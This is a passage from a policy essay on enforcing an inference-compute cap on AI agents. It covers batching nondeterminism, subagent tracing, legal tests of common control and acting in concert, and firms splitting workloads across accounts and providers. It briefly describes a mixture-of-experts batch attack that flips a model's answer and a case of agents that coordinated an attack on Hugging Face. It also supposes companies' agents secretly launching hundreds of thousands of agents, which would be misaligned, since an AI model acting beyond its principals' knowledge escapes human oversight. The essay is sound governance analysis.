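Sharing a batch can also change what a model writes. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chips add up long lists of numbers in pieces, and how they divide a list can depend on the size of the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

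*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reported tests in 12 settings with different chips, numbers of chips and batch sizes. Results varied even when the model always picked the most probable token, but they hardly varied with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), concluded that the same question gets different answers mainly because the load on the servers changes, which changes the size of the batches.

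To measure this effect, Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, with replies of 512 tokens. Typically, the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some replies matched completely. But after the first difference, the rest of the reply usually diverged almost at once. A law that tolerates rounding differences should therefore compare the probabilities of the next token after the same text, because one tiny change can make finished replies very different.

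Preventing the effect altogether would make the server much slower. In one test, a server running 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the software switched the whole batch to slower methods, and the speed fell to 415. The paper's method checks only the requests that need it, so it slows the server less when few do.

Rounding depends on the size and shape of the batch, so the schoolchild's reply might change because 63 other people were using the server, but not because of what they asked. With expert routing, what they asked can matter too. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch, so if other people's tokens fill an expert, the child's token may have to skip it.

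Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that someone who controlled the rest of a batch could use this to change a model's most likely answer to 1 + 1 from 2 to 1. They demonstrated it on a small scale with Mixtral, an open-weight model, after adding a tight limit. Mixtral normally has no such limit and wasn't vulnerable without it. Larger limits or randomly ordering the requests also stopped the attack. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) covers a related privacy risk, in which one user learns what another has written.

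These effects are a problem for any definition based on possible influence, such as Aguirre's causal graph. In continuous batching, a chat that overlaps with two others links them, even if those two never share a step. Chains of such links could put everyone who used a busy server in an afternoon into one causal graph, though none of them contributed to the others' work.

One possible solution is to test whether the contents of other requests in the batch affect a request's output. An auditor would change the words of the other requests, keeping their number, length and position the same, and check whether the probabilities of the request's next token change. If they don't, the requests count separately. Ordinary chats should pass, but requests to a mixture-of-experts model might not if it tightly limits how many tokens each expert can process. The provider could then loosen the limits or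 accept that the requests count together.

The test does not cover signals sent by changing the batch size, for example by flooding the server with requests at agreed times. Such signals would be a poor way to share findings, because a change in batch size only occasionally changes a token.

### What providers already record

Providers already record most of the numbers in the formula. Ansari reviewed the main commercial providers' documentation as of May 2026. Anthropic reports separate counts with each reply for input, output, reasoning tokens, text written to the cache and text read from it. OpenAI reports reasoning tokens and offers caching, and Google has comparable records. Providers bill customers based on these counts, so they have good reason to keep them accurate.

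Providers also tie each request to an authenticated account. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps them for 90 days on its standard tier. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI not to retain what they write, but this need not prevent a compute count, which requires only token numbers and identifiers.

Two inputs to this calculation are often missing. Providers know how many active parameters their closed models have, but customers and regulators generally don't, and usage records don't usually include rejected drafts. Ansari left draft accounting out of his list of oversight mechanisms because he found at most one academic source on it and no provider that offered it.

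He also rates energy monitoring for each request as speculative, because none of the providers he reviewed offers it. However, Luo, Wang and colleagues mention a smaller company, Neuralwatt, that already bills by energy. It divides a server's energy among requests according to each one's share of the tokens being processed. When Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this method, it had errors of 20 to 36%, compared with about 1% for their own.

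### Linking a subagent to the agent that started it

The largest gap for a rule based on agent trees is that the usage counts don't show which agent started which. In the example, the eight requests could have come from one agent with seven subagents or from eight employees working separately.

Software engineers already record this kind of link, using a method called distributed tracing. A single click on a shopping site can set off calls between dozens of programs. To find out which program is slow, engineers attach two identifiers to every call, one for the whole job and one for the call that triggered it. The web standards body W3C publishes a common format for these identifiers, called Trace Context. If each agent's requests carried both identifiers, the provider could add up the compute of all eight agents without reading what they wrote.

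However, tracing was designed to find faults, not to enforce a law. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, but enforcing a cap requires a record of every request. The format also doesn't stop a customer from giving each subagent a new job identifier, which would make one agent tree count as eight.

Providers could make this harder with technology that some already use. According to Ansari, two of the three providers he examined most closely can authenticate tool calls and agent traces, so they can detect alterations. Outsiders can't yet verify these records independently. When an agent starts a subagent by calling a tool, the provider could sign that call and require the subagent to include the signature in its first request. The provider would then know the subagent's parent without relying on the customer's word.

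A customer's program could still discard the signature and start the subagent as if it were new. The law could discourage this by counting all of an account's sessions without a verified origin together. A large company with thousands of unrelated users would then have a reason to supply proper records, because doing so would lower its total. The provider could also compare digital fingerprints, instead of the texts themselves, to check whether a session's first prompt matches text that another of the customer's sessions has just written. Rewording the prompt would defeat this check, so it would catch only careless customers.

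Ansari also considered delegation chains, which record who authorised an agent to act and for what purpose, but left them out for the same reason as draft accounting. The owner-linked identifiers that Tomašev and colleagues propose are enough to count by principal. To count by agent tree, a regulator also needs to know which of the owner's agents belong to the same job, and needs a way to keep that link when a subagent runs on another company's model.

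Even a complete record of which agent started which wouldn't have linked the agents that cooperated at OpenAI in July, because their coordinator hadn't started them. Linking them would also require records of which agents read one another's messages and accepted one another's work. The tools agents use to read and write could log this, but only if the agents used channels the provider monitored.

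## Common control and acting in concert in existing law

Even with complete records of which agents exchanged messages, a regulator would have to decide which exchanges make two groups of agents one system. Lawmakers have faced similar decisions for decades, because any limit on what one person may own, trade or emit gives people a reason to split their holdings or activity among several names. Most of the resulting laws use one of two ideas: things are under common control if one person has the power to direct them all, and people act in concert if they cooperate towards one aim by formal or informal agreement. Nobody seems to have adapted these ideas to inference compute, so the adaptation and test below are illustrations.

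### American shareholders who form a group

Under section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must disclose it on Schedule 13D. This warns other shareholders that someone may be seeking control. If each holder were counted separately, five allies with 4.9% each could own almost a quarter of the company without disclosing it. Section 13(d)(3) therefore treats people as one person if they act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares. The group may have to file once its combined holdings pass 5%.

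The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadline for a first filing from ten calendar days to five business days, and the deadline for an update to two business days after any material change. Investors who aren't trying to influence control can generally use a simpler form, Schedule 13G, and many institutions have until 45 days after the quarter ends to file it.

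Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules define a group. The SEC looks at all the facts. Two people can form a group without an express agreement, but there must at least be signs of coordination towards a common purpose, such as an informal arrangement. Similar actions aren't conclusive, and coincidental contact isn't enough. Evidence in past cases has included strategy meetings, a pattern of coordinated purchases and attempts to recruit others.

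The word "agree" in the test has been disputed. In 2022 the SEC proposed amending one of its rules, partly to make clear that a group doesn't need an express agreement. Many investors objected that ordinary conversations could then make them a group, and some warned that shareholders would stop talking to each other. The SEC replied that it had never meant to remove the requirement of some kind of concerted action. It abandoned the change and instead published answers to seven sample questions.

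Six of the answers are no. Shareholders don't form a group merely by discussing a company, meeting its managers together or jointly submitting a non-binding proposal. The seventh answer concerns a large shareholder who privately tells others that it is about to file a Schedule 13D. The tip is valuable, as one study found that share prices rose by an unusual 7% on average around such filings. If the shareholder wants the others to buy, and they buy as a direct result, they may all be a group, even if nobody has promised anything. Someone who hears the tip and doesn't buy isn't a member.

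### Acting in concert in British takeovers

Britain's Takeover Code generally requires anyone who reaches 30% of a company's voting rights to offer to buy everyone else's shares. The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, in effect treats people acting in concert as a single person and adds up their interests, as Mondaq's *Takeover Panel Consultation on the Presumptions of Acting in Concert* explains. The definition of acting in concert covers people who, "pursuant to an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal), co-operate" to gain or consolidate control of a company, or to defeat a bid for it, according to Akin Gump's *Amendments to Concert Party Presumptions in the Takeover Code*.

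An informal understanding is hard to prove, so the Code lists relationships in which the Panel presumes that people are acting in concert unless they show otherwise. One presumption covers companies when one controls the other or the same person controls both. The threshold for control under this presumption rose from 20% to 30% on 20 February 2023 and now matches the Code's own definition of control (King & Spalding, *UK Takeover Code Changes to Definition of "Acting in Concert"*). The change also extended the presumption to individuals, partnerships and trusts. Options and other derivatives that gain value as the shares rise count towards the 30%, and stakes in investment funds count in the same way as shares in companies (Takeover Panel, *Presumptions of the Definition of "Acting in Concert"*, 2023).

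A presumption only determines who has the burden of proof. If one company owns 25% of another, the Panel no longer presumes that the two are cooperating, but it can still find that they are.

Enforcing rules on acting in concert can take years. Around New Year 2015, three investors and a company belonging to the family trust of the businessman Dave King bought large stakes in the parent company of the football club Rangers within days of one another. King argued that he didn't control the trust's shares. In 2017 the Takeover Appeal Board upheld a ruling that he had acted in concert with the three investors and had to make an offer for the remaining shares. He made the offer in early 2019, four years after the purchases.

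### Position limits and the independent controller

American limits on commodity trading are the closest parallel to an inference cap, because they restrict how much one person may hold at a time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets a maximum number of contracts in certain commodities, such as wheat, so that no speculator can dominate the market. If the limit applied to each account separately, a trader could get around it by opening ten accounts.

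In 2013, the CFTC's aggregation policy added together all positions whose trading a person controlled and all positions in which the person had an ownership interest of 10% or more. It also added together the positions of people who traded under an express or implied agreement. Without an exemption, a 10% ownership interest was therefore enough for aggregation, whatever the owner intended or knew.

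The most useful exemption here covers independent account controllers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), client positions that a fund company leaves to an outside manager don't count together if the manager makes all the trading decisions without the company's day-to-day direction. The company may keep only the minimum control it needs to meet its duties to clients and supervise the trading diligently.

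A similar exemption, in 17 CFR 150.4(b)(2), lets a company leave out the positions of a business in which it owns 10% or more if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions, and written procedures must keep each from seeing the other's trades. They must trade on separately developed systems and can't share the employees who control trading. But if one person holds or controls several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies, those accounts count together regardless of the exemptions.

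A company that relies on the exemption for owned businesses must file a notice, with a senior officer's certificate that it meets the conditions. The CFTC doesn't treat a late notice as a violation if the company files it within five business days of when it knew, or should have known, that it was missing. Anyone claiming an exemption must also prove compliance if the CFTC asks.

*CFTC v. Hunt* (1979) concerned the agreement part of the test. Members of the Hunt family of Texas held soybean futures in their own names, and the family's total was far above the 3 million bushels allowed to one trader. The appeals court agreed that they had broken the limit by trading together. This did not require proof of a written plan, but the case took about two years, and by then the soybean season was long over.

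The CFTC has had trouble with the exemptions too. Markets Media's *Aggrieved Over Aggregation* reports that the agency proposed one for independently managed businesses in 2011 but dropped it from the final rule, and that the commissioners were divided. A 2016 rule restored the exemption. Staff then suspended the requirement to file some of the notices in advance, and extended that relief in August 2019 (Foley, Licht and Kennedy 2019, *CFTC's Division of Market Oversight Extends No-Action Relief from Position Aggregation Requirements*). If large trading firms with compliance departments struggle with advance notices, companies that run agents probably would too.

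### When two plants are one source of pollution

The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter permit requirements on a "major source" of pollution, so a company can gain by describing one large plant as two smaller ones. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has counted facilities as one source only if they belong to the same industrial grouping, stand on contiguous or adjacent land, and are under common control. The EPA wanted the rule to match what a court had called the "common sense notion of a plant".

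EPA originally followed the SEC in defining control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. In letters to state regulators, EPA gradually widened this definition. It considered shared staff, equipment and pollution controls, and sometimes found common control because one business depended on the other as its main supplier or customer.

Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant in Pennsylvania that would turn gas from the neighbouring Keystone landfill into fuel. The two companies had no common owner. Meadowbrook expected to buy all the landfill's gas, but it was also looking for other suppliers and was required to take only as much as it could process. The landfill kept enough flares to burn all the gas itself. EPA (2018) found that its earlier letters could support either answer on whether the plant and the landfill were under common control.

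It therefore narrowed the test to "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other", and only for decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply or are met, so influence is no longer enough. A factory whose contract requires it to process all of a supplier's raw material isn't under the supplier's control if the factory decides how to run its equipment and whether to expand. A company that guards its neighbour's site doesn't control the neighbour either. On this reading, Meadowbrook and the landfill were separate sources, although Pennsylvania had the final decision.

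EPA changed its reading because the old one could produce inconsistent and impractical results. If it had merged the landfill and the plant, the landfill's manager would have had to certify, at the risk of criminal liability, that a plant he couldn't inspect was obeying the law. EPA also thought it unfair to make a company answer for decisions it had no power over. It warned companies not to use the narrower test to split one source artificially. The guidance doesn't bind the states, but in October EPA (2018) applied the same reasoning to a landfill and a gas-to-energy company in Wisconsin. A New Jersey landfill then cited the newer position in asking for a 2009 decision to be reversed, according to a reply from EPA (2019).

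These letters already matter to AI companies because of air pollution rules. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* lists both 2018 letters among its guidance on permits. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* explains that whether a data centre and the power plant beside it count as one source can decide whether their combined emissions cross the major-source thresholds. The environmental law group Earthjustice discusses a gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would exclusively power another company's data centre next door. Its *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* argues that such a plant would meet EPA's test for a "support facility". But EPA considers support under industrial grouping, so the plant and the data centre could be in the same grouping and next to each other, and still be separate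 sources if they were not under common control.

### Holders, accounts and plants

| Existing rule | What a regulator adds up | Who answers for the total | Nearest counterpart under an inference cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share disclosure | Shares | The holder or the group | A principal, or several that cooperate |
| UK Takeover Code | Voting rights | The people acting in concert | Several principals with one project |
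| Commodity position limits | Contracts in all linked accounts | The trader who owns or controls them | A principal with several accounts or agent trees |
| Air-pollution permits | Emissions from linked facilities | The plant's operator | Whoever directs a group of agents |

The holder corresponds best to the principal, since a principal can have several accounts and can pay a fine. A trading account corresponds to a customer account or an agent tree. The plant is harder to translate because adjacent land is a good sign that two workshops belong together, but agents can cooperate from different continents, and strangers' sessions share a chip. The pollution rule's test of who can dictate decisions is the part worth borrowing.

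For an inference cap, control needs to be narrowed, as EPA narrowed it, and the relevant power is the power to decide what agents work on. If the power to cut off a customer were enough, a provider would control every session on its fleet, because it can cut off any customer at any moment. This would bring back the fleet rule, under which twelve million strangers count as one system. But a provider doesn't direct its customers' work just because it can cut them off, any more than a landlord who can switch off the electricity directs the tenants' work.

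Ownership rules are harder to apply to inference compute. A company's shares have recorded owners, but one session may involve a provider's chips, a developer's weights and a customer's money. The 10% rule would also group companies that have little to do with each other. If a cloud company owned 10% of each of two rival laboratories, it would have to add both laboratories' compute to its own, even if it couldn't direct either. The independence exemption might apply, but only after the cloud company had set up procedures to prove that it didn't control the laboratories.

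### Agreement between agents

Securities and takeover law deal with agreements between persons, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. A regulator could still recognise an equivalent of an agreement when one agent proposes a division of work, another accepts, and the second does its share because of what the first sent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did this when they accepted the coordinator's assignments and passed parts of them on.

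The SEC's seventh answer fits these exchanges well. The coordinator's messages resembled the shareholder's tip because they were meant to get other agents to act, and many did as a direct result. An agent that read the board and carried on with its own task would be more like a person who hears the tip and doesn't buy. Copies of a model that all name the same city are only taking similar actions.

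Acting in concert is harder to judge when no human intended it. The July agents don't raise this problem because they all belonged to OpenAI, so a control test would have counted them as one system. But a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent could, while arranging a delivery, start hundreds of thousands of agents to redesign the product together without telling anyone. Neither company would have agreed to this, so a test that required human intent would count two systems.

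Existing law doesn't always require intent to treat separate parties as one. Air permits depend on who can dictate decisions, and the 10% rule depends on ownership. An inference cap could likewise count the two companies' agents together as soon as they divide up the work, and leave fault for a separate inquiry. EPA's concern about fairness applies to that inquiry, since a company shouldn't pay a penalty for agents it couldn't direct, at least until it knew or should have known what they were doing. The CFTC's allowance for late notices rests on the same principle.

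The drawback of this separation is that the cap has no effect until somebody notices, and companies might find it convenient not to look. A duty to monitor their own agents would reduce that temptation, and a "should have known" standard would give the duty some force.

### An illustrative control test

The following test combines the parts that seem to transfer.

1. **Control.** Add together all sessions whose tasks one principal can set or change, whether directly, by contract or through an agent. The power to suspend a customer's service doesn't count.
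2. **Concert.** Add the sessions of different principals while they carry out parts of one plan under an understanding, formal or informal, between the principals or between their agents. Selling a finished product at arm's length doesn't count, and neither does using the same model or behaving alike.
3. **Presumptions.** Treat sessions as joined, unless their operators show otherwise, if one has accepted work from another, if they write to the same store, if the same person pays for them, or if one principal holds 30% of the votes in another.
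4. **Independent controllers.** Count two groups under one principal separately if different people set their tasks, no agent directs both, and neither group can see the other's instructions or unfinished work. The principal may set budgets and general rules. It must have written procedures and logs before it relies on this exemption.

The first part uses EPA's narrow concept of control. Without the exclusion for finished products, the second part could treat every company in a supply chain as one system, much as investors feared that a loose definition would make them a group because they had talked to each other. The third part uses the Takeover Code's method and its 30% figure, which has no particular justification for computing.

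The fourth adapts the CFTC's exemption and helps with large organisations, for which a plain principal rule works badly. An employer with 24,000 people chatting about unrelated matters could count each person's sessions separately, provided the chats don't feed into one another. A firm that gives a thousand agents one set of instructions couldn't count the agents separately, because the same person sets all their tasks. The CFTC's rule on identical strategies has a similar effect.

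### Two departments with one project

Suppose a car maker is developing a new battery. Its chemistry department runs six million agents that search for materials, and its engineering department runs another six million that design the cells and the production line. The two departments have different managers, accounts and model vendors. At 10^13 FLOP/s per agent, each department uses 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 60% of Aguirre's cap. Together they use 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 20% over the cap.

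The car maker's management can set both departments' tasks, so the control test counts them as one system, even though they have separate accounts and vendors. The exemption for independent controllers doesn't apply. Each manager decides what his or her agents do from day to day, but each group can see the other's unfinished work, and the engineers' agents adjust their designs whenever the chemists' agents report a promising material. The company must therefore cut its total by a sixth or run the two groups at different times, since the cap limits the speed of computation.

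The company could instead cut off communication between the departments, except for one finished report a month from the chemists. The exemption would then apply, even though both departments are still working on the same battery. But the separation would remove much of what made the twelve million agents one system, because the engineers' agents could no longer respond to a discovery within minutes. A company would accept that delay only if the two halves of the project didn't depend much on each other, in which case counting them separately is reasonable.

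Moving the chemists into a new company would make the case harder to judge. If the car maker held 25% of the votes, the ownership presumption wouldn't apply. If its contract let it direct the chemists' searches, the control test would still treat the two companies as one. If the contract only required them to swap partial results every day, the concert test would treat them as one. But if the car maker bought a finished material from a supplier that had developed it alone, the two would be as separate as Meadowbrook and the landfill. The test doesn't settle the intermediate case of a supplier that develops a material to the car maker's specifications and takes comments once a fortnight, so a regulator would have to look at how much the comments changed the supplier's work.

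### Groups that form and dissolve in minutes

The main objection is that existing rules rely on things agents lack. Companies have registered owners and traders have named accounts, but a group of agents from several companies may not appear in any register. Courts infer a common purpose from meetings and recruitment, which are evidence of what people wanted.

The filing deadlines are also long enough that a group of agents could form, finish its work and dissolve before any form was due. A shareholder has five days to make a first Schedule 13D filing. The earlier job with 100 subagents took 220 seconds, so nearly 2,000 such jobs could run one after another in that time. The SEC proposed a one-day deadline for updates, but settled on two business days after one commenter replied that preparing an update generally took two or three.

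Defenders of the borrowed rules can answer that lawmakers wrote them for people who were trying not to look like a group. Congress added the group provision because investors acting together could each stay just below the reporting threshold. The British presumptions place the burden on the parties, who know what dealings they had with each other. The CFTC doesn't have to watch independent managers continuously, because it can demand their procedures and records afterwards. Agents may even be easier to monitor than people, since a firm can log every message and every accepted task, while two investors can agree in person without leaving a record.

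This is a good answer to the problem of proof, as long as the logs exist and the agents can't alter them, but it is much weaker on speed. The existing regimes can tolerate delay because much of what goes wrong can be corrected later. A shareholder can file late, a trader can sell the excess contracts, and King could still make his offer after four years. If an inference cap is meant to stop an AI from acting faster than people can respond, a finding of concert two years later comes too late.

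Providers would therefore have to apply the presumptions in software. A provider could add up the sessions that the third part of the test groups together and refuse to start more once the total reached the cap. The customer could argue afterwards that the sessions were independent, though some customers would lose time doing so. That seems tolerable at the proposed cap, since on the 100-billion model only a customer running about ten million agents at once would reach it.

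A company that serves its own agents could run the same check on itself. But the car maker's two vendors, like the engineering firm's three, would each see a customer below the cap and so have no reason to refuse the next session.

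## Splitting one workload across accounts, providers and countries

A firm might split one project among several accounts, providers or countries for ordinary reasons, such as price or reliability, or to escape the cap. Most research on this kind of evasion concerns training. Inference is much easier to split, but there is little research on detecting split inference, so the counting rules and calculations below are illustrations.

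### Why agents are easier to separate than a training run

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After each step they typically combine their changes to the weights so the copies stay the same. Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that each exchange is about as large as the model itself. This is why developers put the chips in one place and join them with special high-speed links.

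For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, one exchange of weights is 1.6 × 10^12 bits. An agent that reports its findings in a 500-token summary sends about 8,500 bits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines training over home internet connections of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. At that speed, one exchange of weights takes about four and a half hours, while the summary takes less than a thousandth of a second to send, plus a delay of about a tenth of a second.

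A fairer comparison accounts for the computation done between messages. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as inference. Suppose each group of chips trains on a million tokens between exchanges, while an agent writes 10,000 tokens before it sends its summary.

| | Size of each message | Compute between messages | Bits sent per 10^12 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
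| Ordinary training | 1.6 × 10^12 bits | 6 × 10^17 FLOP | 2.7 million |
| Training with 500 times less communication | 1.6 × 10^12 bits | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 5,300 |
| Agent that sends summaries | 8,500 bits | 2 × 10^15 FLOP | 4 |

The second row reflects methods that let each group of chips work alone for longer. According to Seferis and Fist, researchers have cut communication about 500-fold this way, but only with models of up to a billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the groups synchronised once every 38 minutes during the training of the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet.

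Even agents that only exchanged text would send far less than this. If each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP and carries about 17 bits, they couldn't send more than 85 bits per 10^12 FLOP. Twelve million agents that each sent a summary every 200 seconds would need about 500 megabits a second in total. Five home connections could carry that, although the agents' computing would exceed Aguirre's cap.

A single session is much harder to divide than a group of agents. When one copy of a model runs on several chips, the chips may have to combine partial results at every layer for every token, so a company couldn't easily make one session faster by spreading it over distant sites. Splitting mainly weakens limits on groups of agents, and a limit on the speed of each session would still work.

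### Many accounts at one provider

The best-documented case of account splitting involved evading a regional restriction rather than a compute limit. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around this restriction to train their own models on Claude's replies. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

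The laboratories used services that resell access to American models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic says it still traced each campaign to a specific laboratory. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their platforms.

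In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a much larger campaign through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total between May and July at over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. These are a competitor's accusations, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports them as such.

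Even this campaign was small compared with the cap. If each exchange took 26,000 tokens, the earlier figure for a typical agent request, and nothing came from cache, the peak was about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s on the 100-billion model. That is less than a fifth of Aguirre's reporting threshold and less than 0.2% of his cap. A project at the cap would be about as big as all of Google's API traffic, so a provider could hardly miss it, however many accounts it used.

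A provider can see every account's tokens, payments and timing, but it can't add up a customer's total use if it doesn't know which accounts have the same owner. Requiring providers to check identities would largely fix this, even if small accounts were exempt. Suppose the law exempted accounts that use less than 10^14 FLOP/s, which is enough for ten ordinary sessions. A firm would need 1.5 million exempt accounts to run a project of 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s entirely through them, about 60 times as many as Anthropic found in February.

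Identity checks would still miss some cases. Resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a check would find a real customer who knows nothing about the traffic. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it, so only ownership records would reveal the connection. Counting all of a reseller's accounts as one system would wrongly combine the workloads of many unrelated customers. For example, some of the accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

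The signs that exposed these campaigns may also be weaker in an ordinary project. Distillation produces tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Agents on a project like the car maker's battery would send requests about chemistry, cell design and factory layout, which look much more like the work of separate customers. Anthropic also had months to investigate, whereas whoever enforces a speed limit needs an answer while the agents are running.

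Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It also requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse. A regulator could combine both practices with the earlier presumption that sessions with the same payer count together.

### Several providers

Splitting a project among providers hides the total from each of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* finds that a training run spread over one provider's data centres is relatively easy to detect, because the provider has all the records, but that one spread over several providers is hard to detect. But it says a developer would need more than ten providers to keep a very large training run under a reporting threshold, and would struggle to find that many with enough chips.

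That reassurance doesn't carry over to a cap on its own. The engineering firm's project uses 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so splitting it between two vendors would keep each half under 10^20. But if every provider had to report any customer above 10^18 FLOP/s to a shared register, the firm would need at least 150 vendors to avoid appearing in it. The register's operator could add up each principal's reports and tell the providers when the total neared the cap. The operator would also have to avoid counting the same work twice, once for the model's vendor and again for the cloud company that rents the vendor its chips.

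Companies already share some information of this kind. Anthropic says it passes technical signs of distillation to other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This sharing is voluntary and concerns suspected fraud, so it wouldn't reveal an honest customer's total compute use.

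Using several vendors isn't suspicious in itself. A Chinese app studio that Anthropic investigated for running fake dating profiles used Claude for the conversations, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies, and a third model to make pictures. The scheme was a fraud, but legitimate developers also divide work among models this way. A regulator should therefore treat the use of several vendors only as a reason to add up the compute across them.

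### What the research on detection assumes

Seferis and Fist offer the most detailed method for detecting a workload that someone has split to avoid a compute rule, which they call compute structuring. Their method covers training and rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run a frontier training job.
- These companies can record each job's total compute, speed and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
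- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The method first sorts jobs by total compute, computing speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. The thresholds are well below the legal limit because a split run consists of smaller pieces. For a limit of 10^26 operations, for example, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs above 10^24. Adding fake activity doesn't help an evader, since it can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that the real work needs.

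The method then examines each customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and also jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed passes a threshold, an inspector investigates.

Seferis and Fist identify one case where this fails: parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. Frontier training has not been shown to work this way, but agents normally do. For the same compute, the agents in the table send over half a million times fewer bits than an ordinary training run. A regulator who lowered the data threshold far enough to catch them would also catch ordinary web traffic.

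The 18-month assumption fails too, because a group of agents can finish a job in minutes. Inference also needs less concentrated hardware than training, so more than ten companies could host part of a project. The practice of adding up each verified customer's computing speed across all providers does carry over to inference, but the sum would have to include jobs that exchange no data. The drawback is that a large employer's unrelated chats would be grouped together until the employer proved them independent.

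Two other detection methods aim only to tell training apart from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that Seferis and Fist's defence fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Its own method relies on training's extra stage, the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular rhythm of training steps in a building's electricity use. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% when the operator wasn't trying to hide. Neither method would separate the twelve million strangers from the twelve million agents, because both groups are doing inference.

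### Making the splitting itself illegal

American banking law prohibits splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, as Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* explains. Someone with $50,000 could avoid a report by making six smaller deposits. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to do this, or to try, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the person is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year, according to FindLaw's text of the section.

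A similar rule for inference might ban dividing work among accounts, providers or countries to avoid a report or stay under the cap. It would cover some cases missed by a rule that only adds up each principal's compute. For example, if the car maker moved its chemists into a separate company in which it held 25% of the votes, just to keep the two totals apart, the move would be illegal even if the control test no longer counted the two companies together. The rule could also cover people who help others split their work, such as a reseller that supplies thousands of false accounts.

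The purpose requirement would protect a firm that uses three vendors because one of them often fails. It would also make cases hard to prove, since a firm that split its work to evade the cap can usually find a commercial reason afterwards. Emails or instructions to agents might show its real reason. Agents could also divide the work without any human wanting to evade the law, for example because one vendor's rate limit had slowed them down. The compute should still count together in that case, but nobody should go to prison for it.

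A bank customer may deposit any amount of cash as long as the bank reports it, so an honest customer usually gains nothing by splitting deposits. A compute cap gives even an honest company a reason to split its workload, because its project could otherwise be too fast to be legal. The ban on splitting would probably work best at Aguirre's reporting threshold, where the law is easy to obey, and so would help regulators find the projects that approach the cap.

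### Identity rules for cloud companies

The American government has considered making cloud companies check identities, though mainly to control foreigners' access to chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by foreigners. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, aims to extend export controls from chips shipped abroad to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. Neither the proposed rule nor the House vote is binding.

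Even in full force, these measures would provide only part of what a cap needs. The engineering firm could be a domestic company that buys tokens and never rents a chip. Neither measure is designed to add up one customer's inference across several companies.

For now, identity checks depend mainly on the providers. Ansari distinguishes the account checks they already make from the full checks that banks make. Seferis and Fist assume that names, billing addresses and card details let a provider identify its customers. The fraudulent accounts at Anthropic used false identities and stolen cards, so a provider also has to verify these details to know who its customers are.

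### Several countries

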